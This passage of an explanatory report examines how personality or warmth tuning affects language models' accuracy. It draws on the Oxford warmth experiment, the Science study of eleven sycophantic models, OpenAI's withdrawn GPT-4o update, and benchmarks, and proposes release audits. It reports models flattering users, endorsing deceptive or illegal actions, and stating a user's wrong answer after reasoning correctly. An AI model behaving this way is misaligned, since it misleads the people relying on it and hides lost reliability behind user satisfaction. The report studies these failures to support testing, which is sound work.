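Researchers also have to choose how strongly to steer. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, raised the strength as far as they could without fluency dropping below 3.5 out of 5. This is a reasonable way to get a usable model, but it makes comparisons between sizes harder to interpret. A model that stays fluent under stronger steering would be steered more strongly, and its accuracy loss could then match or exceed that of a model that loses fluency sooner. Using one fixed strength also complicates comparisons, because it may change one model's personality much more than another's.

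### No trained model above 8 billion parameters

Shi and colleagues concede that their training experiments cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and may not apply to larger ones. They recommend testing whether larger models better withstand warmth, emotional messages and mismatched training data. Their study therefore shows that data can matter a great deal at one size, but not that size matters little.

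The limit also affects their dispute with the Oxford researchers. The neutral control has been run only on models of about 8 billion parameters, and the cold control only on Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, so no model has had both. If small models forget more under the same training, training on control replies would damage the 8B models but not the much larger ones, whatever the tone of the replies. Size could then partly explain the apparent conflict over data and method.

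## What the evidence implies for current and future assistants

The five models in the Oxford experiment all came out in 2024, and none writes out long reasoning before answering. Ibrahim and colleagues gave each one a single short round of warmth training after its developer had finished training it. The strongest assistants of late 2026 often reason before answering, and they get their personalities during a much longer post-training process that their developers mostly keep private.

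That difference could help or hurt. A developer that trains for personality and correct answers together can penalise a friendly but wrong reply as soon as it appears, which the Oxford procedure couldn't do. But post-training also draws on people's preferences between replies. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which replies that matched a user's stated view often got higher ratings, and training for those ratings could reduce truthfulness.

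The Oxford figures, such as GPT-4o's loss of 4.1 points on plain questions, are therefore no reason to expect the same losses from a current flagship. There is still reason for concern, because all five models made more errors in at least some kinds of conversation after being tuned for a warm tone, and this mostly didn't show up in their exam scores.

Current models also make fewer errors to begin with, but only on questions they find easy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested them on hard exam questions, some on reasoning and some on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. Even the strongest assistants still get questions at the limits of their knowledge, where a user's insistence is most likely to change their answers.

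### Comparing released products

On Artificial Analysis's overall capability index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. The best models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a model that always agrees with mistaken users could still score well.

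Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes AA-PersonalityBench as a test of how a model communicates, not whether it is right. The test combines 30 judged personality traits into 8 indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of the model's writing.

Comparing the two rankings could show whether the more capable products also have a particular manner, but not how tuning changed any of them. Suppose a warm assistant gets 5% of questions wrong and a plain-spoken rival gets 9% wrong. The warm assistant's lower error rate wouldn't show that friendliness is harmless, because its error rate might have been 3% before personality training, while the rival's was 9% both before and after. In that case, the training would have added 2 points to the warm assistant's error rate and none to the rival's. Checking this would require the earlier versions, which only the developers have.

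Even the ranking of models by capability depends on their effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, one point below Anthropic's lightweight Haiku 5.5 at its highest. If a comparison of warmth and accuracy ran one model at ten times the effort of another, the difference in their results would mostly reflect effort.

Rankings of models by how much they resist pushback from users are no more stable. Wu and colleagues describe a study of ten models in medical conversations where the user pushed back harder and harder. The study ranked the models in a different order from SycEval, an earlier test of how models respond to rebuttals.

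*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models more broadly, using 48,540 simulated conversations and 809 measures of good and bad behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength. The models differed much more in avoiding harm (a spread of 38.6 points) than in being helpful (15.9 points), so a pleasant and supportive manner may be a poor guide to how else a product behaves. A language model did the scoring, and the majority of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

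### Eleven models that took the user's side

The most prominent study of flattery in released models is about advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports how often models sided with users in three kinds of cases. Cheng and her team took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They picked posts whose readers had mostly decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the deceptive, immoral or illegal actions they were shown, such as forging a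 supervisor's signature. On open-ended requests for advice, they affirmed the user 48% more than people did.

Those three figures average 48.7, so the headline number may be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. A ratio would hardly make sense for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose cases where few people sided with the poster. If people affirm an action 40% of the time, "49% more" means about 60% as a ratio but 89% as a difference in points.

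Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in a conflict they read about and saw a chatbot's reply to it, while others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change. They also preferred the flattering model and were more likely to say they would use it again. The exchanges were short, but Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved, told Scientific American that she has found sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model.

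This study can't show whether personality tuning made any of the 11 models more flattering, because it had no untuned versions to compare them with. It also doesn't measure accuracy loss, since a quarrel between friends has no established right answer. But it is relevant to how a developer would notice a problem. If people prefer the model that wrongly takes their side, satisfaction scores won't reveal that a new personality has made the model less reliable, and may even rise as reliability falls.

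### A withdrawn update and what developers publish

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints about flattery. The company acknowledged that some versions of the model had been "overly flattering or agreeable", as Scientific American reports, and said it was building more guardrails for honesty and transparency.

In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o lost the least accuracy on average when users stated no false belief, yet OpenAI released a version of it that the company later found too agreeable. These findings don't conflict, because the experiment used one mild tuning recipe and OpenAI can change the model in many other ways. But the release is a reason not to rely on a model's size or capability to keep a personality change safe.

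Developers publish a system card, a report on capabilities and risks, with many new models. A card is useful for measuring how personality tuning affects accuracy only if it includes scores for the same model before the tuning. The finished model's score alone does not isolate the effect. Comparing it with last year's model doesn't either, because the developer will have changed much else.

Wu and colleagues checked the official documentation for eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of flattery and verbal habits for the newest releases. They treat statements about communication on release pages as design goals and selected demonstrations. For instance, OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna uses side-by-side examples to show reductions in awkward phrasing and unnecessary detail. Such examples can show that the prose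 improved, but not whether the error rate changed.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning should protect accuracy to some extent, because a model that has worked out an answer step by step is often more confident in it, and a more confident model is less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, although in computer-use tests the extra effort also allows more attempts and checks.

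Reasoning offers only limited protection, because the user reads the final reply and not the reasoning. In Chang's test, GPT-5.1 sometimes worked out the correct sum but gave the user's wrong one, and Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning made models more sycophantic when a prompt told them to please the user. Further training can also interfere with the reasoning itself, as may have happened when Shi and colleagues tuned a DeepSeek model on ordinary chats.

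Reasoning and personality need testing together. The invented figures below are for one model before and after personality tuning, each time with reasoning off and on.

| Setting | Errors before | Errors after | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 10% | 14% | 40 | 1.47 |
| Reasoning on | 4% | 7% | 30 | 1.81 |

With reasoning on, the tuned model makes half as many errors, and tuning adds fewer. Users are better off, even though the odds ratio is higher.

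Wu and colleagues recommend annotating the reasoning and the final answer separately. For personality tuning, this would distinguish a model that can no longer find the correct answer from one that finds it in its reasoning but then gives a more agreeable answer. More training on factual questions might help the first model, but the second needs training examples of friendly disagreement.

### Small losses and large audiences

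On plain questions in the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8.15% to 12.24% after warmth training, or about 41 more wrong answers per 1,000. Mistral-Small's rate rose by 15.1 points, or 151 more per 1,000.

Suppose a general assistant with GPT-4o's accuracy loss answers 10 million such questions a day, and a specialised product with Mistral-Small's loss answers 100,000. The general assistant gives about 409,000 extra wrong answers a day and the specialised product 15,100. The model with the smaller loss gives more extra wrong answers in total once it answers more than about 3.7 times as many questions as the other. A developer with a very large audience therefore has reason to care about a one-point loss, which most experiments so far were too small to detect.

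The calculation assumes that users ask the kind of question the Oxford team asked, though people probably ask many easier questions. It also counts all errors equally, although a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than one about a film. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may be less likely to check its answers.

### Small open models and companion apps

A small model with downloadable weights is attractive for a new companion app because it is cheap to run, its owner cannot withdraw or alter it, and a small team can use LoRA to give it whatever character they like. The strongest closed models offer less of that freedom and can be expensive. Artificial Analysis paid about $10 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 at full effort.

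The research on older open models therefore remains relevant even though the strongest assistants are now far more capable. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded 8B model on friendly conversations is doing almost exactly what the Oxford researchers did, so its results should be closer to theirs than a flagship model's would be.

On companion apps, it is also common for a sad user to have a mistaken idea about their health or family, and warm models did worst in such conversations. A team that tested the warm Llama-8B only with plain questions would have found almost no loss of accuracy, but the model got nearly half of its answers wrong when the user was sad and held a false belief.

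### A before-and-after test for each release

Cheng and colleagues call for behavioural audits to measure a model's sycophancy before release. Rocher and colleagues argue that safety standards focus on capabilities and high-risk uses, and may overlook seemingly harmless personality changes. The experiments on warmth could guide the design of behavioural audits.

The main accuracy check is to compare the tuned model with its own untuned version on the same questions. A developer that mixes personality training into the rest of post-training can train a second copy for comparison, either without the personality examples or with the same examples in a neutral tone. The neutral copy is better for finding the cause of a loss in accuracy.

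The questions should be open-ended and have checkable answers. Multiple-choice scores did not reveal Mistral-Small's losses, and they would miss some problems with warm replies. When asked whether the moon landings were real, one of the Oxford team's warm models replied that there were "lots of differing opinions" and that some people had doubts, but it might well have chosen "yes" on a multiple-choice test. Graders need a category for replies like this, which leave an established fact open without quite denying it.

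The developer should ask each question with and without an expression of sadness, and pair each version with no stated belief, a false belief and a true belief. The true belief helps detect a model that has learned to contradict people regardless of what they say. The developer should run all six conditions at every reasoning setting it plans to offer.

Because both versions answer the same questions, the comparison needs fewer of them than it might seem. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong after tuning, c the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. The accuracy loss is b − c, and its 95% margin of error is about

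1.96 · √[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

Suppose a model answers 7% of questions correctly only before tuning and 3% correctly only after. Its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, small enough to detect a loss like GPT-4o's. If the shares are 3% and 2%, the loss is 1 point but the margin is 1.4, so the test could easily miss it. Reducing that margin to half a point takes about 7,700 questions in each condition. The developer of a companion app could reasonably settle for the smaller test, but a developer whose model answers millions of questions a day should run the larger one.

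The developer should set a limit on the loss in each condition, because an average over all six could hide a result like Llama-8B's. It should also repeat the test at every update, including updates that keep the model's name. Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it in its API with a less repetitive version under the same name. Outside testers who didn't note the date would not know which version they had measured.
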